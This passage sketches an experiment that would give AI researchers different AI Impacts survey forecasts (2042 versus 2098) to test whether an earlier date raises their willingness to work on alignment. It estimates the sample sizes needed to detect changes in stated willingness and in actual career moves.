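An experiment on AI researchers could avoid unbelievable dates by using real forecasts from their own profession. In the December 2024 AI Impacts survey, researchers' pooled forecast was 2042 for machines that could do every task and 2098 for the automation of every occupation. An experimenter could truthfully tell one group the first result and another group the second, then tell everyone both when the study ended. Because the two questions are worded differently, some participants might react to "every occupation" rather than to the year.

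The sample would have to be large. Suppose 30% of researchers would say they were willing to work on alignment, and being told an earlier date raised this to 35%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the study would need almost 1,400 people in each group, which for two groups is about as many as answered the 2023 AI Impacts survey. Real career changes are much rarer. If 2% of one group and 3% of the other moved into safety work over the following years, the study would need about 3,800 people in each group and would have to keep track of nearly all of them.
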